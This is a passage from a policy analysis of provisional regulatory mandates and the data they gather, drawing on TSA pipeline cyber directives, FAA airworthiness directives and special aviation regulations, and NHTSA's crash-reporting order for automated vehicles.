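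TSA wrote both directives to expire after about a year and then kept renewing them. The incident-reporting directive was due to expire on 28 May 2022, and TSA issued its replacement only the day before, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The next replacement, in May 2023, made no substantive changes (Federal Register, 2024). By January 2025 TSA had extended each directive so many times that another Federal Register notice described them as two "series". CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements for pipeline owners* reported that the latest extensions came shortly before the change of administration.

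Yearly renewal sometimes led TSA to reconsider its requirements. When it reissued the protective-measures directive in July 2022, TSA (2022) replaced many prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones, which set a result and let the operator choose how to achieve it. The agency credited extensive input from the industry. TSA revised that directive again in *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024), and the next version dates to 3 May 2025, according to the security company Dragos' summary, *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025). In at least one year, TSA simply extended the other directive.

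The protective-measures directive also needs OMB's approval for its paperwork. TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026) requests approval for the maximum three years and estimates that 100 respondents will spend 80,231 hours a year on the paperwork, or about 800 hours each. An earlier 60-day notice drew no comments. The statute on directives applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so TSA might have argued that it did not need approval, but the paperwork regulations' protection from penalties opens with the same words. TSA told operators that they would not have to respond if the collection lacked a valid control number.

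TSA has moved slowly on a permanent rule. It sought early comments in 2022 and published a proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, in November 2024. The rule would cover about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. Comments closed in February 2025. When the Congressional Research Service reported in late June 2026, five years after the attack, TSA had still not issued a final rule to replace the interim directives, and no later report of one has come to light.

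TSA's directives may have delayed its final rule, since they gave the agency most of what it needed without one. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the same department but had previously given ship and port operators only guidance, published its final cybersecurity rule in January 2025. But the change of administration explains the difference at least as well. The Coast Guard published its rule three days before a new president took office, while TSA was still taking comments, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the new administration's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay TSA's rule.

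A deadline from Congress did not bring quick results either. In 2022 Congress told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which receives the pipeline reports, to issue a final incident-reporting rule for all critical industries by October 2025, but the agency missed the deadline. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) reported that the rule was under White House review as of 1 October 2026 and would probably take effect in early 2027.

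Outsiders also cannot easily tell how far TSA's data shaped its proposal. The TSA notice classifies what operators submit under the protective-measures directive as Sensitive Security Information, which restricts who can see it. Secrecy may be sensible for details of pipeline defences, but an agency can help outsiders judge its data's influence by publishing totals and an account of what it learned.

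### An end date, a review date or no date

An end date creates a risk that the mandate will lapse before its replacement is ready. Short terms increase that risk because they require more renewals, and a missed deadline, a change of government or a lawsuit could block any of them. If the NRC had issued its Fukushima orders for one year at a time, it would have needed seven renewals to keep them in force until the 2019 rule. Assuming, purely for illustration, that each renewal had a 95 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance of all seven succeeding would have been about 70 per cent. With three-year terms, the NRC would have needed only two renewals, and the chance would have been about 90 per cent.

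TSA could renew the pipeline directives each year, so it never had to choose between a permanent rule and a return to the voluntary guidelines. An end date forces that choice only if the law limits the number of renewals or requires the agency to publish a proposal before renewing.

With a review date, the mandate continues while the agency reconsiders it, so a late review does not leave the public unprotected. The usual failure is that the agency lacks the time or interest to do more than publish a document, and changes nothing. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2014) reports that agencies told auditors that reviews they had chosen to do led to action more often than reviews required by a law or directive. Agencies presumably choose to review rules they already suspect are faulty, so this does not prove that compulsory reviews are useless, but it does suggest that a date alone achieves little.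 A review clause is stronger if it specifies the question and the data, requires a published answer, and gives outsiders a right to sue if the agency misses the date, as plaintiffs did over the air-pollution standards.

Renewing an information collection approval already involves a review of this kind, because the agency must explain at least every three years how it has used the data. The agency could make that explanation more useful by also reporting what the data imply for the permanent standard.

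If the mandate has no end date, the agency avoids both lapses and repeated renewals, but the mandate can continue for years without a decision. The NRC had a reason to avoid this delay, because its orders did not cover future plants and a rule would. Many agencies lack that reason. When an order already covers every company the agency cares about, the agency can more easily postpone finishing the permanent standard.

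The choice between an end date and a review date depends on whether more damage would come from ending the mandate too early or keeping it too long. If a lapse could lead to irreversible harm, protective limits should continue until the agency formally decides to end them, with a review date to prompt that decision. An end date is better suited to costly limits on a risk that may prove small. A single mandate can use both approaches, and its reporting duty could expire on the same day as its OMB approval, so that the agency has to justify both together.

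The agency has to count back from the mandate's end date to work out when to propose the permanent standard. The FAA took about 17 months to turn its powered-lift proposal into a published rule, and the NRC took about 45 months with section 50.155. Under a three-year mandate, an agency at the FAA's pace would have to publish its proposal by month 19, based on the data collected by then. At the NRC's pace, it would have to publish the proposal nine months before the mandate began.

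## Setting interim duties while data are gathered: aviation

The FAA imposes interim duties through airworthiness directives, which usually have no end date, and Special Federal Aviation Regulations (SFARs), which usually have one.

An interim airworthiness directive normally goes through four stages.

1. Someone finds a defect, and the FAA concludes that other aircraft of the same design probably have it or will develop it.
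2. The FAA orders operators to inspect their aircraft at once and repair any damage they find.
3. Operators report their findings to the manufacturer or the FAA.
4. Once engineers understand the cause, the FAA replaces the order with a directive that prescribes a lasting remedy.

The best outcome is a "terminating action", a repair or modification after which operators can stop the special inspections. But an interim directive does not commit the FAA to reaching the fourth stage. In its 2019 order on the Boeing 737, the agency wrote only that it "might consider further rulemaking" once a final remedy had been identified.

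### Cracks in the Boeing 737 NG

The Boeing 737 NG, the generation before the 737 MAX, has a part nicknamed the "pickle fork" that attaches the fuselage to the wing structure. According to AVweb's *FAA Orders Inspections Of 737NGs Over ‘Pickle Fork’ Cracks*, Boeing designed the part to last 90,000 flight cycles (normally one take-off and landing each), and about 7,000 of the aircraft were in service. In September 2019, Boeing found cracks in several 737-800s that had flown only about 35,600 to 37,300 cycles. FlightGlobal reported that workers in China were converting these aircraft from passenger jets into freighters.

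The FAA signed a directive on 30 September and brought it into force on 3 October without taking comments first. Aircraft with 30,000 cycles or more needed an inspection within seven days, and those with 22,600 to 29,999 needed one within about their next 1,000 cycles. Aircraft with fewer cycles could generally wait until they reached 22,600. Airlines had to repeat the inspection at least every 3,500 cycles and repair any crack before the aircraft flew again, although the FAA could permit a flight to a repair base.

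Airlines also had to send Boeing the result of each aircraft's first inspection within three days, even if they found nothing, which let Boeing calculate the share of inspected aircraft with cracks. On 10 October, a week after the directive took effect, Boeing announced that airlines around the world had inspected 810 aircraft and found cracks in 38, or 4.7 per cent (Shepardson, 2019, *Cracks found on 38 of 810 Boeing 737 NG jets inspected globally*). The South China Morning Post later reported that about 1,000 aircraft had reached the inspection threshold and that fewer than 5 per cent had cracks.

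Neither figure applies to the whole fleet, because airlines were inspecting their most heavily used aircraft first. Applying 4.7 per cent to all 7,000 aircraft would give about 330 with cracks, probably far too many for that date. The results also showed that the seven-day deadline did not cover every cracked aircraft. SBS's *Qantas to step up checks for Boeing 737 cracks* cited anonymous sources who had told Reuters that Qantas found cracks in an aircraft with about 26,700 cycles and Southwest in one with about 28,500. Both aircraft had the longer deadline.

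The interim duty was cheap. The FAA estimated that each inspection would take one hour of labour and cost $85, and that each report would cost another $85. With 1,911 affected aircraft on the US register, one round of inspections would cost $162,435. A consultancy cited by SBS estimated that repairs would cost $400,000 per aircraft. The FAA had no firm data on repair costs when it issued the directive, but it could still defend the order because only airlines that found a crack would have to pay for a repair.

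### What the reports changed

The first reports led to a new directive within six weeks. Four aircraft had cracks outside the area the FAA had told airlines to inspect, so the agency widened the inspection from two fasteners to eight on both sides of the aircraft. The new directive took effect on 13 November 2019, five days before the comment period on the first one closed.

At that point, the FAA concluded that the deadlines for first inspections were adequate. It relied on damage tolerance, an established method in which engineers assume that metal will eventually crack and schedule inspections to find the cracks before the part becomes too weak. FAA regulations already set the minimum strength that a damaged structure must retain.

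Suppose a crack becomes visible 6,000 cycles before a part falls below its minimum strength. If mechanics inspect the part every 3,000 cycles, they have two chances to find the crack. If reports then show that the crack grows faster and leaves only 4,000 cycles, the same schedule may give them only one chance. Inspecting every 2,000 cycles would restore the second chance. Crack reports are useful to the FAA because it already has a strength requirement and a method for revising inspection intervals when new evidence arrives.

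Boeing had been receiving inspection reports and cracked fittings that airlines had removed. Based on engineers' analysis of both, the FAA proposed in September 2020 to require more frequent repeat inspections for all the aircraft and an earlier first inspection for the 737-900ER. The proposal would also relax the schedule for some aircraft that airlines had inspected early. For example, if an airline had inspected a 737-600 at 15,000 cycles, the existing directive required another inspection at 18,500, but the proposed schedule would let it wait until 22,600.

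Airlines argued during the comment period that they were sending more data than Boeing still needed. American Airlines and Hainan Airlines asked for 30 days to report instead of three, and Southwest and Boeing suggested ten. The FAA agreed to ten days because Boeing already had so much information, but refused 30, saying that Boeing and the agency still relied on the reports to prepare repair instructions, understand the cracking and eventually develop a terminating action. A regulator can therefore relax a reporting duty as evidence accumulates without ending it.

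The FAA also confirmed that airlines had to report only the first inspection of each aircraft under the directive, even if later inspections found cracks. This saved work but limited what Boeing could learn about how the cracking developed. Southwest pointed out that Boeing's maintenance limits separately required airlines to report any crack within ten days. Those reports would reveal new cracks, but without reports of clean inspections Boeing could not calculate how often later inspections found cracks.

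The FAA later concluded that visual inspections might miss cracks in a strap meant to serve as a backup if the main fitting failed. By January 2024, it had learned of a visible crack in the strap on an aircraft whose main fitting had no visible crack. It had also received reports of cracks that extended from one fastener hole to the next. The agency proposed a directive adding ultrasonic inspections, which use sound waves to find hidden damage. It finished the directive in March 2025, and the new rules took effect on 13 May, according to the FAA.

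The table summarises the four directives.

| In force from | Evidence behind it | Required inspection | Reports to Boeing | Called interim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2019 | Cracks found during freighter conversions | Visual, around two fasteners | Within 3 days of the first inspection | Yes |
| 13 November 2019 | Cracks outside the inspected area on four aircraft | Visual, around eight fasteners | Still required | Yes |
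| 8 June 2021 | Analysis of reports and removed parts | Visual, on a revised schedule | Within 10 days of the first inspection | Yes |
| 13 May 2025 | Strap cracks that visual inspections might miss | Visual and ultrasonic | Not required | No |

The chain took more than five and a half years and did not produce a terminating action. The 2025 directive made a better inspection, rather than a redesigned part, the permanent standard. Airlines must still repeat the inspection, which now takes four hours instead of one and costs an estimated $340 per aircraft each time. The FAA no longer calls the duty interim or requires airlines to report their findings.

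The FAA issued the later directives much more slowly than the first two because it took comments first. The revised inspection schedule took effect nine months after the FAA proposed it, and nearly 16 months passed before the ultrasonic inspections became compulsory. Airlines may have followed Boeing's newer instructions voluntarily during those periods, but they could legally continue with a schedule, and later a method, that the FAA no longer considered adequate. An agency that expects to correct an interim duty several times needs a quick way to correct it as well as to impose it.

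In comments on the last directive, Sun Country Airlines warned that the ultrasonic inspection could give false alarms at some fasteners. It asked to inspect those aircraft more often instead of replacing the fitting before the next flight. The FAA refused because it had no data showing that flying with a suspected crack would be safe, but it offered to consider a later repair deadline for any operator that submitted enough data. An airline that wants a less costly duty thus has a reason to produce and share evidence.

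### When the FAA does not ask for reports

The FAA (2026) took a different approach in a February directive on the Airbus A350. Solder fatigue in electronic modules that help control the aircraft had triggered warning messages to operators. The directive requires operators to replace affected modules on a schedule set by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. A used module of the affected type can go back into an aircraft only if it has flown fewer than 9,000 cycles and fewer than 50,000 hours.

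The technical material behind the European directive calls for operators to send certain information to Airbus. The FAA left that out under the heading "No Reporting Requirement". It gave no reason there, but a comparison with the 737 case suggests that it did not need the reports to write the rule. Boeing still had to discover how far the cracks extended and how to deal with them, while the A350 directive already identified the cause and the part to replace. More reports might still have helped Airbus improve the module.

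All three directives that required reports on the 737 carry the same control number from the White House budget office, which suggests that the FAA relies on one standing approval to collect such reports. If so, that explains how it could demand reports within three days of an inspection without going through the ordinary approval process.

### Powered-lift aircraft and SFAR No. 120

Unlike the 737 directives, which dealt with a new defect in a familiar aircraft, SFAR No. 120, the powered-lift rule, covers aircraft that had not yet entered civil service when the FAA published it in November 2024. At that time, no civil powered-lift aircraft had a type certificate, the agency's approval of a design. Several manufacturers had applied for one, and the industry wanted to start carrying paying passengers as soon as the aircraft were approved. The FAA expected the aircraft to fly workers to offshore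 oil rigs, serve as air ambulances and carry passengers within cities.

The existing rules did not fit powered-lift aircraft. Many operating rules applied only to "airplanes", "helicopters" or "rotorcraft", so powered-lift operators could have escaped requirements that ought to cover them. The rules for small commercial operators did not specify what qualifications a powered-lift pilot needed. The training rules were circular because pilots needed qualified instructors and flying experience in powered-lift aircraft, but there would be hardly any of either when the first design was approved.

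The FAA divided its response between permanent and temporary rules. It made permanent changes where it could draw on its experience with aeroplanes and helicopters, such as requiring powered-lift pilots who work for commercial operators to meet qualifications similar to those for pilots of these aircraft. It put the alternative routes to a pilot certificate into the ten-year SFAR. It did not change the requirements for approving aircraft designs, because it could already assess an unusual design individually as a "special class". An agency facing a new technology can therefore limit its provisional rules to the questions it cannot yet answer.

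The SFAR deals with the shortage of instructors in stages. A manufacturer's pilots gain experience during the test flights and crew training needed to certify the aircraft. Once they have the necessary ratings, they train instructors from flight schools, training centres and commercial operators. Those instructors then write their own courses and train other pilots.

The FAA also reduced some requirements for experienced pilots. Most of the reduced requirements apply only to pilots who already hold a commercial certificate and an instrument rating (permission to fly without visual references) for another category of aircraft. These pilots need 35 hours in command of a powered-lift aircraft instead of 50, and can complete up to 15 of the 35 in an advanced simulator. No powered-lift simulator had yet qualified for this use, but the FAA expected some to qualify soon.

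The FAA changed its proposed rules on flight controls in response to comments. It had proposed that pilots train in aircraft with two sets of controls, so that an instructor could take over, but some manufacturers were designing aircraft with only one set. The final rule lets pilots train in those aircraft if the instructor can reach the controls and intervene immediately. Alternatively, pilots can do all their instruction in an approved simulator and then fly the aircraft alone under certain conditions. The FAA can also approve other arrangements if new technology makes them safe. Commenters also persuaded the FAA to set performance-based requirements for some operations.

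The FAA was stricter in requiring the pilot in command to hold a separate type rating, a qualification for one model, for every powered-lift aircraft he or she flies. It did not group models into classes because their controls and handling varied too much and it lacked the operating data to identify what they had in common. This leaves the agency to determine during the ten years which models are similar enough for pilots to move between them without a full new qualification.

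The strict rule will make that question harder to answer from flight operations, because no pilot can legally command a second model without qualifying on it. But training records could help. If pilots who already fly one model consistently learn another in a few hours and make few errors in tests, the FAA would have evidence for putting the two models in the same class. If they repeatedly revert under pressure to how they operated the first model's controls, the FAA would have a reason to keep the ratings separate.

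Ten years is long for a temporary rule, but the FAA will have less time than that to learn from it. The rule took effect on 21 January 2025, when there were no certified aircraft to observe. If the first ones entered service three years later and the FAA again took 17 months to turn a proposal into a published rule, it would have about five and a half years to collect operating data before it had to propose a replacement. The earliest data would also come from few aircraft, probably flown by unusually experienced pilots, because the first people to qualify will include the manufacturers' test pilots.

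### Robinson helicopters and SFAR No. 73

The FAA's *Robinson R-22/R-44 Special Training and Experience Requirements* (1995), known as SFAR No. 73, shows that a temporary rule can last a long time. It imposed extra training and experience requirements on pilots of two light helicopter models and on the instructors who teach in them. The rule had an expiry date and took effect before the FAA had considered public comments.

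The FAA then repeatedly postponed that date. In a 1997 notice of the same title, it proposed extending the rule and amending its requirements. It proposed another extension in November 2002 and adopted it in a final rule in January 2003. A further rule in 2008 moved the expiry date to 30 June 2009. A month before that date, the FAA issued a rule that set no new expiry date and kept the requirements in force until the agency revised or rescinded them.

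The FAA restored an expiry date 15 years later. It said in the Federal Register in October 2023 that it wanted time to refine the requirements before moving them to a permanent place in its regulations. The FAA's *Robinson Helicopter R-22 and R-44 Special Training and Experience Requirements* (2024) set a five-year term ending in 2029. The FAA said the 2024 rule made the existing requirements neither stricter nor more lenient. *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 73* was still among the rules on pilot certification in August 2026.

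The FAA has already indicated that it wants to keep the requirements in some form, so the work left before the new date is mostly to settle their wording and where to put them, not to test whether pilots still need the extra training. If the FAA makes the requirements permanent in 2029, they will have been temporary for 34 years.

The extra training requirements may still have prevented many accidents, and a regulator would be foolish to remove a successful safeguard just to see what happened. But their long duration is not evidence that they work. The FAA would need to know how many hours pilots flew the two models before and after 1995 and how many accidents they had, especially accidents of the kind the training addresses. Even then, it could only compare accident rates before and after, because the requirements applied to everyone who flew the models.

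The rule does little to supply this evidence. Its three sections cover who must comply, what training and experience they need, and when the rule expires, but none is devoted to reporting. The FAA could still learn from ordinary accident investigations. In contrast, the airlines inspecting their 737s had to report results even when they found nothing wrong, and the agency could see within weeks that its first order was too narrow.

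### What made the data usable

The FAA could learn quickly from the 737 inspections because it knew which aircraft to cover and how much each had flown. But NDTV reported that the agency initially asked US operators to check 165 older aircraft and that the true number was more than 200. The directive still covered the aircraft missing from the first count because it set deadlines by flight cycles rather than relying on a fixed list.

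Sending the reports to Boeing also helped, because the company could examine the damaged parts and design repairs. But Boeing could lose money if the part was found to be defective. The FAA reduced the risk of bias by reviewing the inspection findings itself, rather than relying only on Boeing's conclusions, before it expanded the search in November 2019.

Independent investigators give aviation another source of evidence, but they too depend on what companies are required to record. Cockpit voice recorders capture radio calls and other sounds on the flight deck. Until recently, US rules required them to keep only the last two hours. If a crew kept flying after a near miss, the recording could be overwritten before anyone realised it mattered.

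The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recordings were lost, and asked the FAA in October 2018 to require 25 hours of recording. By January 2024, lost recordings had hampered its investigations of at least 14 more events. The FAA proposed the longer period in December 2023, and Congress required it in 2024 for many newly built aircraft. The FAA's final rule, published in February 2026, extended the requirement to other new aircraft that must carry a recorder.

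The FAA estimated that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. Yet the agency took more than seven years after the NTSB's request to require the longer recorder, and the rule does not cover aircraft already in service. Independent investigators can identify missing data and ask for better records, but they cannot require them. A regulator designing a provisional mandate should decide early how long companies must keep their raw records, because it cannot recover deleted recordings if new questions arise later.

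Powered-lift aircraft lack some of the advantages that made the 737 data useful, above all a large existing fleet. By a common statistical rule, if a fleet flies *n* hours without an accident, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence range for its accident rate is about 3/*n*. A new fleet that flew 20,000 hours without an accident could therefore still plausibly have a true rate as high as 15 per 100,000 hours. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 per 100,000 hours, operators would need about 300,000 hours without an accident, and they would have to start again if the design changed enough to make the old hours irrelevant. The FAA is unlikely to have that much data on each model for years, so near misses, equipment faults and pilots' training results will probably be more useful to it at first than accident counts.

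## Specifying what must be reported: crashes of automated vehicles

When companies began testing automated cars on American public roads, NHTSA had no regular way of learning about their crashes. It relied on news stories, police referrals and voluntary calls from companies, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Older rules required some manufacturers to report deaths and injuries. But according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, filed with OMB, those reports arrived quarterly, covered only cases in which someone outside the company had alleged a defect, and did not identify vehicles with automation.

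NHTSA closed this gap with its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which demands information. It issued the order under the Safety Act, the main federal statute on vehicle safety, which lets it require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". NHTSA amended the order within weeks. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) moved the reports to an online portal without changing the substance, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA made larger changes in its *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) and its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which is the current version.

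### Who must report

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with a copy. They include carmakers, suppliers of automation hardware and software, and operators of automated fleets. Owners, drivers and independent dealers do not have to report. A company that enters the market later does not have to report until NHTSA adds it to the list.

NHTSA served its crash-reporting order on 108 companies in June 2021. The 2023 version named about 114 and the current one names 106, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). In 2025 the agency dropped Apple and the robotaxi company Cruise, and added newcomers such as Bot Auto. Naming companies makes clear who has to report, but the agency has to keep the list up to date.

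The reporting duty covers two kinds of technology. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must pay attention throughout. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5 on the same industry scale) performs the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over on request. Prototypes count as automated driving systems even if a safety driver sits behind the wheel.

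### Which crashes count

A crash is any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's vehicle does not have to touch anything. When an automated car brakes sharply and two cars behind it collide, the collision counts as a crash if someone alleges that the braking contributed.

The system must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash because the system had handed control back a second before impact. A car going 60 miles an hour covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so the window also includes some crashes in which the human driver had been in control for some time. NHTSA accepts this because handing over takes time and drivers may be confused about who is in control. In 2023 it widened the definition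 of "engaged" to include failed attempts to switch the system on. Walters and Watkins (2023) highlighted this change, among others, for the industry in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*.

The deadline runs from the day the company has notice of the crash, and almost anything counts as notice, including a lawsuit, a customer complaint or a news report. The company must report even if it has not verified the allegation or disagrees with it. But it has no duty to look for crashes or to find out more about those it has reported.

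These definitions leave companies little room for judgement about whether to report. The order sorts crashes by severity, and most amendments have dealt with how it does so.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days; a vulnerable road user must have been struck |
| Air bag deployment or tow-away only | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days; tow-aways for automated driving systems only |
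| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly | Monthly, whatever the damage | Monthly, if the damage or circumstances meet a threshold |
| Later updates | Monthly, if there was new information | Monthly, for any material new information | Monthly, for listed fields of five-day reports |
| A month with nothing to report | Report saying so | Report saying so | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | Each reports | One reports, unless another has materially different information |
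| End date | 29 June 2024 | 5 April 2026 | 24 April 2028 |

"Vulnerable road users" are people who are not in a vehicle with more than three wheels, such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Companies have never had to report minor crashes involving Level 2 systems. NHTSA requires more information about automated driving systems because they do all the driving, and probably gets it more easily because they record more.

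### What NHTSA gained and lost in 2025

The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, but NHTSA often did not begin its follow-up for several days. The agency also said that most companies contacted it immediately about noteworthy crashes without waiting to file the form. It therefore extended the deadline to five days and dropped the compulsory update on day ten. First reports may now be more complete. However, the change weakens oversight in the rare case of a company with something to hide, which is the least likely to call voluntarily and now has four more days before it must file a written report. NHTSA itself said in 2026 that it wanted reports soon after a crash "while the evidence is still fresh".

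Under the earlier versions, a fleet operator and the developer of its software might each report the same crash. NHTSA found that the duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion, because staff could not always tell that two reports described one event. Requiring only one report per crash makes the totals more reliable but removes a check. Two companies with different interests may describe an event differently, and the agency can use discrepancies to decide what to investigate. A company with materially different information must still file its own report, but it cannot know that its information differs unless it has seen the other company's report.

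Ending the monthly "nothing to report" form removed the work that looked most pointless, since about 114 companies could have filed up to 1,368 reports a year without describing a single crash. But the signed form was evidence that a company had no crashes. Without it, a month with no reports may also mean that the company forgot to report or closed its testing programme. NHTSA checks police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints for crashes that companies have missed, but these sources are unlikely to include minor ones. In the Boeing 737 inspections, by contrast, airlines had to report clean results.

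Under the new damage threshold, a company must report a minor crash of an automated driving system if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000. It must still report a less costly crash if its vehicle was the only one involved, or struck another vehicle or an object. The threshold mainly excludes low-damage collisions in which someone else ran into the automated car, often while the car was stationary. NHTSA had reviewed thousands of reports before the change and judged such "fender benders" less likely to lead to action.

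That is reasonable for finding serious defects quickly but less helpful for learning how automated cars affect other drivers. If a software update makes a car stop unexpectedly at green lights, it may at first cause several minor rear-end collisions, each costing $600 to repair. NHTSA acknowledged that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary, and it relies on injuries, air bag deployments and complaints to find the serious cases.

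Two narrower changes also removed data. Manufacturers no longer have to report Level 2 crashes that end only in a tow-away. The 2023 order also counted a crash as involving a pedestrian or cyclist if that person had allegedly influenced how any of the vehicles drove, whereas the current order counts it only if the person was hit. Suppose a car with Level 2 assistance brakes hard for a pedestrian and another car hits it from behind, with no air bag deployment or hospital treatment. The manufacturer had to report that crash within a day under the 2023 order but no longer has to report it, although it shows how the system reacts to pedestrians.

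NHTSA also shortened the form. The 2023 order let companies claim confidentiality for the system's hardware and software versions, while the 2025 order refers instead to the name of the "automation version". This suggests that the form now collects less detail about versions. If so, it is now harder to tell whether a software update made crashes more or less common, which is one of the most useful things to know about a product that changes after sale.

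NHTSA estimates that the changes cut the annual work of reporting from 31,319 hours to 19,208, or 39 per cent. The new thresholds took effect on 16 June 2025, and NHTSA publishes the earlier reports in a separate archive. Because the thresholds differ, an analyst who wants a series spanning both periods has to restrict it to crashes that every version of the requirements covered, such as those in which an air bag deployed.

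### Confidentiality and penalties

Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the automation version, the written narrative, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (the conditions the system was designed for). NHTSA decided in advance that nothing else on the form could be a trade secret, since similar facts about ordinary crashes are already public. To protect part of a narrative, a company must bracket the words and send a separate request with reasons. The agency then withholds the bracketed words until its chief counsel decides on the request.

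Because the order itself settles what is confidential, NHTSA doesn't have to argue over every report and can publish the data monthly. But the three exceptions include the information outsiders most need to work out why a crash happened. A researcher may learn that a car hit a cyclist on a wet road, but not what the car did beforehand or whether it should have been driving itself there. NHTSA also removes personal information, including the exact day and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number, which makes it harder to match a report with police records. The agency's own investigators see the full text.

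A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the full daily rate, a report filed 30 days late would cost $836,220. NHTSA can also ask the Department of Justice to sue for the information. A new version of the order does not excuse violations of earlier versions.

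### What the reports have produced

From 16 June to 31 December 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its contact with companies under the order contributed to the opening of seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Those results are considerable for a reporting requirement that NHTSA estimates costs the whole industry about $2.4 million a year in labour. In its summary, NHTSA does not say how many of the defects would have been found anyway through complaints or the press.

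NHTSA expects far more reports than it was receiving in late 2025. In its application to OMB, it forecasts 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 Level 2 crash reports. At the late 2025 rate, the annual figures would be about 950 and 1,440. NHTSA explained that the Level 2 forecast allows for wider adoption, but also called it consistent with the number of reports received under the revised order, which doesn't seem to match the published count. Part of the difference may come from comparing a count of reports with a count of crashes. If volumes stayed near the late 2025 level, initial reports would take companies about 4,800 hours a year at two hours each, so NHTSA could add some questions before the burden reached the level it has already judged acceptable.

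The order's declared purpose is to support investigations, and research is secondary. NHTSA uses the reports to choose crashes for follow-up and to look for patterns, and says they may later help it build models that identify which events need immediate attention. In 2026 some commenters asked NHTSA to organise the database for research, as it does with its other crash data, but it promised only to consider better ways of presenting the information.

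### Why the counts mislead

The most serious omission is that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. For this reason, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the public downloads the data, warns against comparing companies.

Unequal detection makes the problem worse. An automated fleet vehicle usually has several sensors and a data connection, so its operator hears of a crash almost at once. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and only some send data to the manufacturer after a crash. Otherwise, the manufacturer may learn of the crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. A company that invests in better monitoring will therefore report more crashes and may look more dangerous. The order's broad definition of notice does not help when no information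 reaches the company.

Under earlier versions of the order, companies also sometimes reported a Level 2 system as an automated driving system, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct this. The agency now sorts crashes by the type of system the company says was engaged, and puts those with no stated type in a third file. Because the two categories have different reporting thresholds, a wrong label can affect whether a crash appears in the data as well as where.

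The totals of 517 and 787 do not show which technology is safer, because Level 2 systems are in millions of cars and automated driving systems are in far fewer. But companies must report minor crashes only for automated driving systems, and they also detect more of those systems' crashes.

### Turning counts into rates

To compare companies, an analyst has to get mileage from another source, such as an operator's own publications, and check that it covers the same vehicles, places and months as the crash reports. For Level 2 cars, the relevant mileage is the distance driven with the system engaged, not the car's total.

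The crash rate depends on the number of miles driven. The 517 reported crashes would amount to 5.2 per million miles if automated driving systems had driven 100 million miles during the reporting period, and 2.6 if they had driven 200 million.

The next example uses invented figures for two companies that sell cars with Level 2 systems. The figures cover only crashes in which an air bag deployed, because these crashes are easy to define and have been reportable under every version of the order.

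| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 60 | 30 |
| Miles with the system engaged | 20 million | 15 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Share of its crashes that the company learns about | 95% | 50% |
| Estimated actual crashes | 63 | 60 |
| Estimated actual crashes per million miles | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Company A reports twice as many crashes as Company B. Dividing by mileage reduces the ratio to 1.5, and also allowing for undetected crashes gives Company B the higher rate. NHTSA collects neither mileage nor the share of crashes each company learns about. That share is harder to obtain than mileage, but an agency could estimate it by sampling police reports of crashes involving a company's cars and checking how many the company had reported.

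The crash counts are also small enough for chance to affect the rates. If crashes are independent random events, the 95 per cent range for the reported rate is about 2.3 to 3.9 per million miles for Company A and 1.3 to 2.9 for Company B. These ranges overlap, and they do not include the uncertainty about detection.

The 30-second window adds a smaller error. If a driver switches the system off and crashes 20 seconds later, the crash counts but the last 20 seconds of driving do not. A system that often hands control back in difficult traffic will have more such crashes. An analyst can check the size of this error by recalculating the rate without crashes in which the system was off at impact, if the reports give enough detail to identify them.

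Comparing all reported crashes would make automated cars look worse than they are relative to human drivers. Official statistics on ordinary crashes depend largely on police reports, and many drivers never call the police about a scraped bumper, but the operator of an automated fleet must report a scrape if its vehicle struck something. Limiting the comparison to crashes involving air bag deployment or hospital treatment would be much fairer.

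### Whether the order is in force

The order is in force until 24 April 2028, because the 2023 and 2025 amendments each restarted the three-year term. The 2023 version would have expired on 5 April 2026, but NHTSA replaced it almost a year earlier.

NHTSA's authority to penalise companies for not reporting is less secure, because it also depends on OMB's approval of the paperwork. The agency began with a six-month emergency clearance (NHTSA, 2021), which is longer than the 90 days in the paperwork regulations, although the Paperwork Reduction Act itself allows up to 180 days. On 6 March 2023, OMB approved the collection for three years.

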